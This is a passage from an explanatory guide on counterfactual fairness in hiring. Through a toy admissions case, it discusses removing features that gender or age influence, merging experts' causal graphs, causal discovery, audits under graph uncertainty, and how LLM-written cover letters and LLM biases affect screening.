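3. Replace the names of clubs and colleges with the part that matters for the job, such as "captain of a university team".
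4. Repeat the gender and age checks on the redacted letters, with a newly trained model.
5. Check whether ratings of the redacted letters still predict performance as well as before.

The third step is the hardest to automate. Chen and Xiao point out that a rule can delete a separate field such as nationality, but removing clues spread through ordinary sentences means removing the sentences too.

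### When a language model writes the letter

Employers used to learn something about applicants from tailored letters because writing one took effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short contracts, from 2021 to mid-2024. They used a language model to score about 1.6 million of the letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one engaged with the particular job. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value better letters, because applicants who spent longer on a letter scored higher, and hired workers with better letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

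In April 2023 the platform added a button that writes the cover letter. Letters written with it averaged 11.9 points in 2024, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT, and those that took more time tended to score lower. Across all letters in 2024, the score no longer predicted whether a hired worker would do the job well, and the value of a better letter had fallen from $26 to $15.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the same button using a simpler measure of tailoring, the keyword overlap between letter and job post. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Both studies use data from the same platform, so neither independently confirms the other. Applicants on that platform spent about a minute and a half on a letter even before ChatGPT, so a PhD application, which takes much longer, may have kept more of its value.

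The link also weakened by 36% for letters written without the button. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers may have begun to give less weight to every polished letter, which would mean less credit for applicants who still write every word themselves. But some applicants who didn't use the button may have used ChatGPT on their own.

Under Alice's score, applicants who already write well can lose out when everyone uses the same writing tool. Anna's letter gets an 8 and Berta's a 7, which gives Anna 2 extra points and puts both women at 92. If all four candidates use the tool and every letter gets a 9, Anna scores 94 and Berta 96, so Berta passes and Anna fails. Among the freelancers, the tool also improved letters less for those who had already written well.

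Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or pay in the five months after the launch, but those totals could stay the same even if employers were hiring different people.

Employers did shift their attention to other information. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation on the platform, which comes from past jobs, grew 22% stronger. The nearest equivalent in Alice's score is job experience, the only feature that both gender and age influence. If the university retrains its model after letters have lost their value, the model may give experience more weight, which could make the score discriminate more.

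A writing tool can also add gender cues to a letter that had none. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave language models 30 anonymous job profiles, each under 40 different names, and asked for a German résumé with a short cover-letter passage. They then deleted the names, merged the masculine and feminine forms of job titles, and trained a simple model to predict whether the name had been a man's or a woman's. It was right for 82.5% of the texts from ChatGPT and 87.7% of those from Gemini.

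Much of the difference came from one word. Under women's names, the tools more often used *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist. Under men's names, ChatGPT more often used the gendered *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*. The redaction had merged these two into one form but left *Fachkraft* unchanged. If Anna and Adam both used such a tool, their names alone could make their letters differ, which would add an arrow from gender to the text. Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants leave their names out of the prompt. An employer that has a model summarize letters should likewise delete the names first.

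The choice of tool can matter too. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that in simulated screenings, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B each favored candidates whose résumé summary the model had written itself over candidates with human-written summaries, although the researchers kept the content the same.

These effects disadvantage one gender or age group if the groups use the tools differently. Use varies between individuals. About 47% of the workers in the study by Cui and colleagues used the button for fewer than a tenth of their applications, and about 26% used it for more than nine tenths. Suppose that 60% of an employer's male applicants and 40% of its female applicants use a tool that raises a letter's rating by 2 points. Men's letters then gain 0.4 points more than women's on average, which is worth 0.8 points in Alice's score. An employer can use an anonymous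 survey about gender, age and writing tools to check whether its own applicants differ in this way.

Alice's graph would allow only a score based on the letter alone, and that score would now largely measure whether an applicant used a writing tool, which one, and how well the tool's style suits the grader. The applicant's own work still matters somewhat, since Cui and colleagues found that workers who spent longer editing the tool's draft were more likely to get the job. To measure writing ability again, the university could have candidates write a short text under supervision, although style and the grader's bias could still let gender and age affect the rating.

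## Remove every feature that gender or age influences

Gender cannot affect a score through a feature that the score does not use. The university in the toy case could therefore delete department, final mark and job experience, all of which gender influences in Alice's graph, and score candidates on the remaining features. Kusner and colleagues proved that such a score is counterfactually fair if the graph is correct.

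### Counterfactual fairness as a formula

An employer rarely knows an applicant's background factors exactly, so the definition compares probabilities of scores instead of single scores. In the notation that the same four researchers used a year later (Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*), a score is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

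for every applicant, every possible score y and every value a′ that the protected attribute can take.

| Symbol | Meaning | For Anna |
|---|---|---|
| A | the protected attribute, or several together | gender |
| a | the applicant's actual value | woman |
| a′ | any other value | man |
| X = x | the applicant's other features | information systems, mark 70, and so on |
| U | the background factors | talent, interests, luck |
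| Ŷ(a, U) | the score that results from value a and background factors U | 92 |
| P(… \| X = x, A = a) | the probability, given what the employer knows about the applicant | |

Suppose that, given Anna's file, there is a 60% chance that she would have studied computer science as a man and a 40% chance that she would still have chosen information systems. Under Alice's score, the left side is 92 with certainty. The right side has a 60% chance of being 104, which is Adam's score, and a 40% chance of being 95. The 95 is higher than 92 because a man would have had one more year of experience even in the same department. The two sides differ, so the score fails.

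After the vertical bar, both sides contain Anna's real gender and résumé, which serve as evidence about her background factors. Only the value inside Ŷ changes, so the formula does not compare Anna with a man who has the same résumé. If being a man adds 4 points to a mark, a man and a woman who both have 70 differ in their background factors, 66 for him and 70 for her, so a fair score may rank the woman higher.

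The formula applies to each applicant separately, so it is stricter than a rule about averages. Loftus and colleagues describe a decision in which half of all people would succeed only with one value of the protected attribute and the other half only with the other value. Changing everyone's value leaves the success rate at 50%, even though the attribute decides every case.

Counterfactual fairness does not require accuracy. Silva (2024), one of the four researchers who proposed it, points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that an employer who flips a coin for each applicant satisfies the definition.

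### Why deleting descendants is enough

Kusner and colleagues prove in Lemma 1 that a score is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of the protected attribute. The proof follows the three steps for computing a counterfactual. The letter in Alice's graph, for example, is not a descendant of gender. The first two steps, inferring the background factors and changing the gender, leave the letter unchanged. The third step recomputes every variable, using the letter's own equation and those of its causes to recompute the letter. Gender appears in none of these equations, because otherwise the letter would be a descendant of gender. The letter therefore keeps its value, whatever the background factors are.

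If none of a function's inputs change, its score doesn't change either, so the two sides of the formula are equal. The proof applies to a minimum-rating rule as well as to a neural network.

The lemma gives a sufficient condition, and some scores that use descendants are also counterfactually fair. In the toy case, the computer science department marks 4 points higher than information systems. If the university took 4 points off the marks of computer science graduates and used nothing else, Anna and Adam would both score 70. The two influences cancel only because the correction exactly matches the difference in marking. Kusner and colleagues also build scores from estimates of hidden ability or from residuals, but these methods need equations that Lemma 1 does not.

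### What is left of Alice's score

| Protected | Features to delete | Variables the score may still use |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | department, mark, experience | age, letter |
| Age | experience | gender, department, mark, letter |
| Gender and age | department, mark, experience | letter |

The university protects only gender, so a model can still use age. Alice had not planned to use it, but older candidates tend to have more experience, so a model trained on age and letter would score them higher. Suppose each additional year of age goes with half a year of experience on average. If a year of experience is worth 3 points, a year of age is then worth 1.5, and David, at 41, gets 25.5 points more than Bruno, at 24, for his age, even if David has never worked.

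If the university protects only age, it deletes only experience. Berta then catches up with Bruno at 92 points, but Anna, with 86, is still 9 points behind Adam, with 95. A newly trained model could also use gender directly. An employer that must avoid both kinds of discrimination has to list both gender and age as protected before it deletes any features.

If gender and age are both protected, only the letter remains. The university can train a new model on the letter alone, or keep the old equations and replace the deleted features' contribution with an average, as Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018) do in *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*. Department, mark and experience together gave the first four candidates 80.75 points on average, so under the second option each candidate gets 80.75 plus twice the letter rating. The cut-off is still 95.

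| Candidate | Alice's score | Score with the letter only |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 92 | 96.75 |
| Adam | 104 | 96.75 |
| Berta | 92 | 94.75 |
| Bruno | 95 | 94.75 |
| David | 117 | 94.75 |

Anna and Adam now both pass, and Berta and Bruno both fail. The two people in each pair have the same background factors, so they should get the same result.

Removing every feature that gender or age influences also removes information about merit. Two women from the same department with marks of 60 and 90 get the same score if their letters are equally good, although gender cannot explain the difference between their marks. Zennaro and Ivanovska concede that their method discards a lot of information. This loss is the reason to look for methods that keep the part of a mark that gender did not influence.

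David loses most, because his ten years of experience no longer count. The formula allows no difference between the actual and the counterfactual score in either direction. The rule therefore excludes the influence of age whether it helps or harms an applicant, and it can hurt the older applicants it is meant to protect.

Anna gains, but if experience really does help with a PhD, she starts with less of it than Adam. Silva discusses this problem for students and borrowers from disadvantaged groups, who may face the same obstacles after admission as before it. He argues that institutions should bear more of the consequences of failure, for instance by making it easy to transfer to another program. He would also allow an ordinary prediction to filter out extreme cases first, but that filter would use the deleted features again, so gender could still determine who gets through.

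### When nothing is left

Outside toy cases, this rule often leaves no features to use. Kusner and colleagues wanted to predict first-year grades at American law schools from an entrance test and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex influenced both, so removing every influenced feature would have left them nothing to predict from. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, consider features free of such influence "so rare as to be virtually non-existent".

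In their experiments, Rosenblatt and Witter replaced the deletion method, which Kusner and colleagues call "Level 1", with a model that drops only the protected attributes. Silva objects that this is unawareness, which is close to the opposite of what Kusner and colleagues proposed. Readers who find results for "Level 1" should check which of the two methods the researchers ran.

One more causal influence would put the university in the same position. If gender affects the letter's rating, through the grader's bias or a difference in style, the rating has to be removed too. Every candidate then gets the same score, and the university has to draw lots or choose in some other way.

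The features that remain after deletion may still be unsuitable for hiring. A child's gender does not change how much schooling the parents had before the birth, so a score based on the parents' education satisfies Lemma 1 for gender, but it would favor applicants from educated families. The rule excludes only the influence of the listed attributes, so the employer still has to check whether each remaining feature is relevant to the job.

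If the employer protects only age, a score that ranks applicants by year of birth still satisfies the definition, because year of birth is a cause of age and not a descendant of it. Kusner and colleagues advised protecting such causes too, but Silva stresses that this advice was never part of the definition. The choice of protected attributes is a value judgment that people have to make, so the employer has to list year of birth as protected.

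### What the employer needs to know

Deleting features takes far less causal knowledge than computing a counterfactual. The employer has to know which features gender or age influences, but not the equations that describe the influence. Earlier, the counterfactual of a mark of 75 was 71 or 70, depending on which equation linked group and mark. Once the mark is deleted, that choice doesn't affect the score. It also doesn't matter whether gender affects the mark only through the department, as Alice assumes, or also through the markers, because the employer deletes the mark in both cases.

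This is an advantage because nobody can fully test the equations. According to Kusner and colleagues, infinitely many sets of equations would fit the same data even if researchers could run experiments on every variable. A missing arrow is easier to test. For example, the university can check whether a name affects the rating of a letter by giving graders the same letters under men's and women's names.

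After deletion, the employer can also score applicants without knowing their gender or age. Correcting women's marks requires each applicant's gender, which is a problem when someone declines to give it. The letter-only score is calculated the same way whether or not an applicant answers. The employer still needs this information for past applicants to check which features depend on gender or age.

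An outsider can verify the result by comparing the model's list of inputs with the graph, without examining the model's internals. The check has to cover how each input was produced. If the grader read the whole résumé before rating the letter, the rating may depend on the department, and gender would then influence the score again.

Biased outcome labels also do less harm, because a model given only a letter without gender clues cannot mark women down as past committees did.

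All this depends on Alice being right to leave out the arrows she did, and a mistake about one input matters more in a score with few inputs. Suppose the grader takes a point off Anna's letter because of her name. In the original score, she loses 2 points out of 92. In the letter-only score, 2 points are the whole difference between the better and the weaker letters, so Anna fails at 94.75 while Adam passes.

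### Do equal counterfactuals mean equal selection rates?

Demographic parity is the requirement that scores have the same distribution in every group, or

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′).

Demographic parity compares the scores that groups actually get, regardless of what caused them. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness amounts to the same thing. To prove that a counterfactually fair score satisfies parity, they start from the fact that each man's score has the same distribution as if he had been a woman. The men's scores as a group therefore match the scores they would have had as women. If background factors are distributed alike among men and women, those scores also match the ones women actually get.

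The second step can fail for a letter-only score. Suppose 100 men and 100 women consider applying, and in each group half write letters that score 8 and half write letters that score 6. Suppose also that weak letters discourage women more easily than men, so that all the men apply, but only 75 women do, 50 with the better letters and 25 with the weaker ones. If the university accepts everyone whose letter scores 8, it takes 50 of the 100 men (50%) and 50 of the 75 women (67%). Gender has not changed anyone's letter, so the score is counterfactually fair, but the selection rates differ.

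Loftus and colleagues describe the same mechanism in police stops, where officers' choice of whom to stop can create a link between race and drug possession that does not exist in the population. Year of birth can create such a link between age and cover letters, for example if schools used to teach letter writing more thoroughly.

Deleting features therefore produces demographic parity when the remaining features, taken together, are independent of the protected attribute among applicants. If the university selects men and women at different rates using its letter-only score, either the graph is missing an arrow or the men and women who applied differ in some other way.

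Rosenblatt and Witter also argue the converse, that a trivial change can make any score with demographic parity counterfactually fair. They treat the original score as the applicant's hidden trait and define a new score equal to that trait. Because of parity, the trait is independent of gender, and changing the gender doesn't change it.

Rosenblatt and Witter's construction can count an unfair score as fair. As an extreme example, suppose men's and women's letter ratings have the same distribution, symmetric around 5, and the university gives each man his rating and each woman 10 minus hers. Men's and women's scores then have the same distribution. Anna's letter is rated 8, so she gets a 2, but as a man she would have got an 8. Under the construction, Anna has a hidden trait of 2, which she would also have had as a man, so the score counts as fair.

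Silva calls this mistake reification, treating a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. His own, less contrived counterexample replaces each mark with its distance from the average for the applicant's gender, measured in standard deviations. If men's and women's marks both follow bell curves, the adjusted marks have the same distribution for both genders. But whether an applicant would have the same adjusted mark as the other gender depends on the correlation between the mark a person would get as a man and the mark they would get as a woman. If that correlation is 0.6, applicants half a standard deviation above the average for their gender would, on average, be only 0.3 above it as the other gender. No data can establish the correlation, because nobody has both marks.

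Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model. Their result applies when the analyst can choose the model afterward. An employer that starts from a causal graph, as Alice's university does, cannot do that, so equal selection rates do not show that its score is counterfactually fair.

### Can gender be a cause at all?

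The formula assumes that one can change Anna's gender and leave her background factors alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this makes no sense for a social category. Causal graphs rely on modularity, the assumption that one can alter any single arrow without disturbing the others. In their example, a graph might show being Catholic as the cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection. But these practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is, so without them the box marked "Catholic" no longer represents the same thing.

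They think gender works the same way. Part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman is that more men than women apply to mathematics departments and that people think of mathematics as a male subject. An arrow from gender to department treats gender as a separate trait that exists first and then produces the choice. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would rather draw diagrams of what makes up a category, and debate which practices wrong people because of their category.

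A person can also have more than one counterfactual version. Jessica Hullman's blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard …* quotes Lily Hu's example of Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7. His white counterpart could have the same 3.7, or 3.9 after an adjustment for the racial gap at his school, or 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby. Whether an employer treated Jamal fairly may depend on which of these counterparts he is compared with.

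Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing gender" is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, a researcher can change the name on an application, and a school can change the advice it gives to girls. Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that sex and race can be causes, because a rejection is made unfair by the chain of events that leads to it from the applicant's sex or race. Their reply works well for a single link, such as the effect of a name on a grader, but less well for a whole life, because people would disagree about which specific changes to include.

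Bynum and colleagues accept that such interventions may not be well defined. They ask instead what would have to be different about an applicant, with the same gender, for the outcome to change. In their example, an employer hires everyone from the majority group but only qualified applicants from the minority. Comparing what applicants in each group need to get the job reveals the discrimination without imagining anyone in another group.

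The objection is stronger against methods that compute a counterfactual mark than against deletion. The university can delete the department without deciding who Anna would have been as a man. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, Lemma 1 no longer makes sense as a guarantee about Anna's counterfactual self. But points for a computer science degree would then reward something that is itself part of gender, so the objection gives little reason to put the department back.

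## Decide what to remove when experts disagree about causes

Under Alice's graph, the university had to delete department, mark and experience, but the head of the computer science department also asked Bob for a graph. Zennaro and Ivanovska made the two graphs differ only in one arrow between variables and one input to the score, but these differences change which features the university may use.

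### Bob's graph

Bob has read the same reports on the computer industry as Alice, so he also draws an arrow from gender to job experience. He agrees that age influences experience and that the department influences the mark. Unlike Alice, he draws no arrow from gender to department, and he lets age influence the score.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Does gender influence department? | yes | no |
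| Features that gender influences | department, mark, experience | experience |
| Inputs to the score | department, mark, experience, letter | the same four, and age |
| Inputs left after removing what gender influences | letter | age, department, mark, letter |

One missing arrow frees two features, because in Alice's graph gender reaches the mark only through the department.

The head should first ask Bob why he left the arrow out. He may believe that nobody would have chosen a different department if their gender had been different, which is a claim about causes. Or he may think it is acceptable for gender to affect the score through choice of department, in which case he should still draw the arrow. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, warn against confusing these two kinds of disagreement, since better data can sometimes settle which arrows exist but cannot settle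 whether an influence is legitimate. They propose "Causal Cards", on which analysts write down the assumptions and omissions behind a claim about fairness, and Bob's reason for leaving out the arrow belongs on one.

If Bob's claim is about causes, the university can check one of its consequences. Nothing on a résumé causes gender, so if there is no arrow from gender to department, men and women should come from information systems equally often. In the toy pool, 40% of the women and 10% of the men do. With 100 applicants of each gender, that gap is about five times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. Bob could still be right if gender affects who applies from each department, and data on applicants alone cannot rule that out. Voting on arrows makes sense only for questions that such checks can't settle.

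### Why no voting rule works in every case

Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, proved that with three or more variables, no rule for merging the experts' graphs can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of graphs, as long as no expert's own graph contains a loop.
- The merged graph never contains a loop.
- Whether the merged graph has a particular arrow depends only on what the experts think about that arrow, and the rule does not favor "arrow" over "no arrow" or the reverse.
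- No single expert's graph always wins.

Majority voting on each causal arrow can fail by producing a loop, even when no single expert's view contains one. Suppose three experts disagree about marks, job experience and letters. The first thinks that good marks win jobs and that jobs teach people to write. The second thinks that jobs teach people to write and that good writers get better marks. The third thinks that good writers get better marks and that good marks win jobs. Each arrow gets two votes out of three, so the merged graph runs from marks to jobs to letters and back to marks.

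The theorem is less of an obstacle in hiring than it sounds, because a résumé has dates. Bradley and colleagues show that if the experts agree on the order in which things happened, and let only earlier things influence later ones, no voting threshold can produce a causal loop. Gender comes before the department, and the department before the final mark. Job experience is harder to place because people work both before and after their degree, but the university can split it into two variables.

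Another way to avoid loops is to require more votes for each arrow. With m variables and n experts, the threshold must be above n × (m − 1)/m to rule out loops for every possible combination of graphs. The toy graphs have seven variables including the score, so nine out of ten experts would have to agree on an arrow. Bradley and colleagues note that such a rule may leave a merged graph with few arrows or none. This is a serious drawback for a fairness rule, because a missing arrow lets a feature into the score, so the university keeps more features as it requires more agreement that gender influences something.

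Zennaro and Ivanovska drop the condition that each arrow be judged separately. Their procedure goes through the arrows in order of their distance from the score, breaks ties by a rule such as alphabetical order, and rejects any arrow that would close a loop. The resulting graph never has loops, but it can depend on the order. Bradley and colleagues point out that whoever sets the order could choose it to get the graph they want.

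In the three-expert example, suppose everybody also agrees that gender influences job experience. All the disputed arrows are equally far from the score, so the procedure takes them in alphabetical order, and the name of a variable can change which features the university may use. If the variable is called "job experience", the arrow from job experience to letter comes first, then the one from letter to mark, and the procedure rejects the one from mark to job experience. Gender then influences all three features, so the university may use none of them. If the variable is called "work experience", the arrows from letter to mark and from mark to work experience come first, and the procedure rejects the one from work experience to letter. Gender then influences only work experience, so the university may use letters and marks.

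Voting on arrows can also hide an influence that every expert accepts. Bradley and colleagues describe experts who agree that one variable affects another but disagree about what lies in between. Suppose three experts all think that gender influences marks, one through the department, one through biased markers and one through paid work during the degree. No arrow out of gender gets more than one vote, so the merged graph shows no influence of gender on marks.

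Since descendant removal only needs to know which features gender influences, the university could ask experts that question directly for each feature. Loops can't arise because nobody has to assemble a graph, and the three experts who agree about marks would have their answer counted. But this method can also miss an influence. Suppose one expert believes that gender influences the department and that the department influences the mark, a second believes only the first claim, and a third believes only the second. Each claim has a majority, but only one expert thinks that gender influences the mark. A cautious university would remove the mark if either the votes on the separate claims or the direct vote pointed to an influence.

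### Remove first or merge first

Zennaro and Ivanovska offer two procedures, which differ only in the order of their steps. Both treat gender as the protected attribute and use strict majority voting, so with two experts an arrow is kept only if both experts drew it.

In the first procedure, Alice and Bob each remove the variables that gender influences in their own graph, and the head then merges what is left. In the second, the head merges the complete graphs and then removes the variables that gender influences in the merged graph. The table shows the number of votes for each arrow into the score.

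| Input to the score | Votes if the head removes first | Votes if the head merges first |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | 2 | 2 |
| Department | 1 | 2 |
| Mark | 1 | 2 |
| Experience | 0 | 2 |
| Age | 1 | 1 |

Removing first leaves only the letter. Merging first drops the arrow from gender to department, because only Alice voted for it, and keeps the arrow from gender to experience, because both experts did. The head therefore removes experience and scores candidates on department, mark and letter. Protecting age as well as gender would change neither result, since age has only Bob's vote and both experts agree that it influences experience.

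With Alice's weights, who passes depends on the procedure. As before, an average replaces the contribution of each removed feature, and the cut-off is 95.

| Candidate | Letter only (remove first) | Department, mark and letter (merge first) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 96.75 | 90.5 |
| Adam | 96.75 | 99.5 |
| Berta | 94.75 | 96.5 |
| Bruno | 94.75 | 96.5 |
| David | 94.75 | 91.5 |

Adam is the only candidate who passes both times. Merging first treats Berta and Bruno equally, because they differ only in experience. But it puts Anna 9 points behind Adam, 5 for the department and 4 for the mark that goes with it. If Alice is right, Anna would have got Adam's score as a man, so the merged score is not counterfactually fair. If Bob is right, Anna would have chosen information systems as a man too, and the 9-point gap has nothing to do with gender. The procedure guarantees fairness only under the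 merged graph, which differs from both professors' graphs.

Zennaro and Ivanovska call removing first "prudent" and merging first "compromise-based". Removing first protects against an influence that only one expert has noticed, but one unreliable expert can leave nothing in the score. Merging first filters out such mistakes, but it treats a missing arrow as evidence that there is no influence. Bob may have left out the arrow only because he never considered it, and his omission would still override Alice's reading of the Berkeley study. Merging first is therefore easier to defend when every expert has considered every arrow.

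An employer that programs the procedure for removing first has to choose between two versions of it. In the printed steps, a feature that any expert flags disappears from every expert's graph. In the worked example, each expert's graph loses only the features that expert flagged. The two versions give the same result with Alice and Bob, but they differ if a third professor, Carol, agrees with Bob on everything. The printed steps then leave age and letter, while the method of the example leaves age, department, mark and letter, because Bob and Carol outvote Alice. The printed steps fit the "prudent" description better.

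The other detail is a likely misprint. The printed test adds an arrow if the vote accepts it "or" if it creates no loop, but the explanation requires both. As printed, the test would add any arrow that a single expert drew, as long as it created no loop. Merging first would then keep Alice's arrow from gender to department and leave only age and letter.

### The published scores, rebuilt by hand

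In their other paper on the toy case, Zennaro and Ivanovska added equations to both graphs and scored a female and a male applicant with the same listed values.

| | Woman | Man | Both, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's model | 4.720 | 2.720 | 3.022 |
| Bob's model | 3.340 | 2.840 | 2.312 |

The gaps make sense only if the listed department, mark, experience, letter and age are background factors, to which the equations then add gender's effect. Neither professor includes gender in the score, so two applicants whose final values for these features matched would get the same score. Under this reading, the man's score is exactly what the woman would have got as a man. By that test both models are unfair, here in favor of women, by 2 points in Alice's and 0.5 in Bob's. Bob's gap comes entirely from job experience, the only feature that gender influences in his graph.

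The printed equations do not quite reproduce the table. Alice's scores match only if her gender coefficient is 2 instead of the printed 1/2, and Bob's match if the last term of his score is age divided by 100. These are probably misprints, and they do not affect the method.

The correction replaces the features it rules out with an average, which Zennaro and Ivanovska compute by simulation. Each model then gives both applicants the same score. In Bob's model, the corrected score of 2.312 is lower than either original score, so the correction removed more than gender's effect, probably because these two applicants were better than average on the removed features.

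The result depends on which applicants are averaged. For Alice's model, a hand calculation over all applicants gives about 3.03, close enough to the simulated value of 3.022. Averaging only over applicants from the same department gives about 3.21. This lets gender affect the result again, even though it looks more precise, because in Alice's graph gender influences who is in the department.

The same mistake would undo the letter-only score, which gives everyone the same 80.75 points for the deleted features. If each candidate instead got their department's average, Anna would get 76 points and the three from computer science 82.3. Anna's total would drop to 92 and she would fail, while Adam's would be 98.3. Software that fills in missing data with the average of similar applicants does this if it uses department to decide who is similar.

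The head could also average the two corrected scores, which gives both applicants 2.667. That average is fair under both graphs only if each model leaves out every feature that gender influences in either graph. If Bob's corrected score still used the department and Alice were right, gender would influence the average.

Averaging the experts' probabilities, instead of their finished scores, can create a link between two factors that every expert considers unrelated. Suppose Alice thinks that 20% of applicants are women and 20% of letters are good, Bob thinks that both figures are 60%, and both say that gender and letter quality are unrelated. Then Alice expects 4% of applicants to be women with good letters and Bob expects 36%, which averages to 20%. The shares of women and of good letters each average 40%, so the combined figures imply that half of the women write good letters but only a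 third of the men do. Bradley and colleagues therefore recommend merging the experts' graphs first and then combining the numbers within the merged graph.

### Graphs that the data settle only in part

Without experts, or with experts who cannot agree, an employer can let an algorithm look for the graph. Causal discovery algorithms of one common type test which variables go together and which links vanish when another variable is held constant. Suppose the records show that gender and mark are related, but not among people from the same department. Three graphs fit this pattern equally well:

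- Gender influences the department, which influences the mark.
- The mark influences the department, which influences gender.
- The department influences both gender and the mark.

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, sort variables by whether gender influences them in the causal graphs that remain possible. A variable is a definite descendant of gender if gender influences it in every one of these graphs, a definite non-descendant if it does so in none, and a possible descendant if it does so in some but not all. In the example, the mark is a possible descendant because gender influences it in only one of the three graphs.

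The employer can then use only the definite non-descendants, or add the possible descendants and accept some risk that the protected attribute still affects the score. Zuo and colleagues tested both options on simulated data from random graphs with ten variables. Changing the protected attribute did not move the strict score, which used only definite non-descendants. It moved the riskier score by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.200 for a score that left out only the attribute itself. The strict score's prediction error was 1.14, against 1.03 for the riskier score and 1.07 for one built with knowledge of the true graph, so part of the strict score's error came from uncertainty about the graph and not from the fairness requirement.

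For gender, the employer can often avoid this choice. Zuo and colleagues proved that if none of the variables causes the protected attribute, every other variable is either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant. In the example, two of the three graphs have an arrow into gender. Ruling them out leaves the graph in which gender influences the department and the department influences the mark, so the mark is a definite descendant. Some other arrows may stay undecided, but they don't affect the choice of features.

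Alice and Bob both draw gender with no causes, and two such graphs that fit the data equally well must agree about what gender influences. Alice and Bob disagree about that, so with enough data one of their graphs must fit worse than the other.

"Definite" here assumes that the algorithm found the right links. Zuo and colleagues applied the method to 395 students in a mathematics course, with sex as the protected attribute. It identified only four descendants of sex: study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Others of the 32 attributes in the file might depend on sex too weakly to detect in so few records, and the method would treat those as safe. The resulting score had an unfairness of zero, but the counterfactuals for real students also have to come from the learned graph, so the test cannot detect an influence that the algorithm missed.

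The method also assumes that no unrecorded variable influences two of the recorded ones and that the records are not a selected group. Applicant pools rarely meet the second condition.

With many features, even the search for a partial graph becomes unreliable. Six variables allow about 3.8 million graphs without loops and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, so errors in many small tests can add up. In *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, Chikahara (2026) groups the variables and looks only for arrows between the groups. In one example, an employer hiring for physically demanding work groups its data into gender and nationality, physical test scores, medical results and education. Where the arrows stay ambiguous, training penalizes the largest unfairness that any possible graph implies. This protects groups of people on average but is weaker than counterfactual fairness, so it would not guarantee that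 Anna gets the score she would have got as a man.

### Check the verdict under many graphs

An employer that has already built a score can test whether its fairness depends on the choice of graph. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, propose the following audit:

1. State what is certain, for example that nothing influences gender.
2. Draw many random samples from the data, with replacement, and run a discovery algorithm on each.
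3. List every graph that fits each result, and estimate equations for each graph.
4. Use each graph to compute every person's features with the other gender, and score them again.
5. Report how much the share of changed decisions varies between graphs.

A test of the audit used artificial data with a binary protected attribute and two features. Without any prior knowledge, the audit estimated that one model would have accepted 21% of the people it rejected if their attribute had been different, with a range of 0% to 68% across the causal graphs. Assuming that the features could not influence the attribute raised the estimate to 60%, with a range of 50% to 71%. Assuming instead that the attribute did not directly affect the first feature lowered it to 0.3%, with a range of 0% to 5%. Because all three estimates came from the same data, a narrow range does not show that the assumptions are right,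 and someone who wanted the model to look fair could get that result by adding a single assumption.

Valério and colleagues audited models on American census records, with sex as the protected attribute. At first they found no clear discrimination, and the result was very uncertain. After they ruled out any causal influence on sex, age, race or native country, they found with high confidence that the models disadvantaged women, even though the discovered causal graphs agreed with each other less than before. The employer should therefore look at how much the fairness result varies across the graphs, since experts can disagree about many arrows that don't affect it.

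The range still covers only the graphs that one algorithm tends to find. Zanna and colleagues ran three discovery procedures on the same census data, and one procedure found influences of sex and race that were absent or unresolved in another's results. *Causal Humility* accepts "undetermined" as a finding in such cases.

Estimates from different causal graphs may also differ only because of noise. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026), a study of heart failure data, estimated that the protected attribute had a direct effect of −6.88% under a benchmark graph and +3.17% under a discovered one, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero.

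An employer could use such an audit to remove any feature that gender influences in, say, more than a tenth of the graphs. Setting that limit is a finer-grained version of the choice between removing first and merging first. Related work on recourse, which means advising rejected people on what to change, shows the drawbacks each extreme can have. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) looked for advice that would work under many candidate graphs. In one simulation with 20 graphs, all 100 people could get advice that worked under 60% of the graphs, 95 could get advice that worked under 80%, and only 38 could get advice that worked under 90%.

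In a larger simulation, relaxing the requirement raised the number of people who got advice from 341 to 436 out of 1,000, but the number whose advice worked fell from 251 to 184. Recourse is a different problem from choosing features, so the figures do not carry over. But an employer that relaxes its limit because it has too few features left runs a similar risk, since some of the inputs the score gains may carry gender.

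### People who never applied

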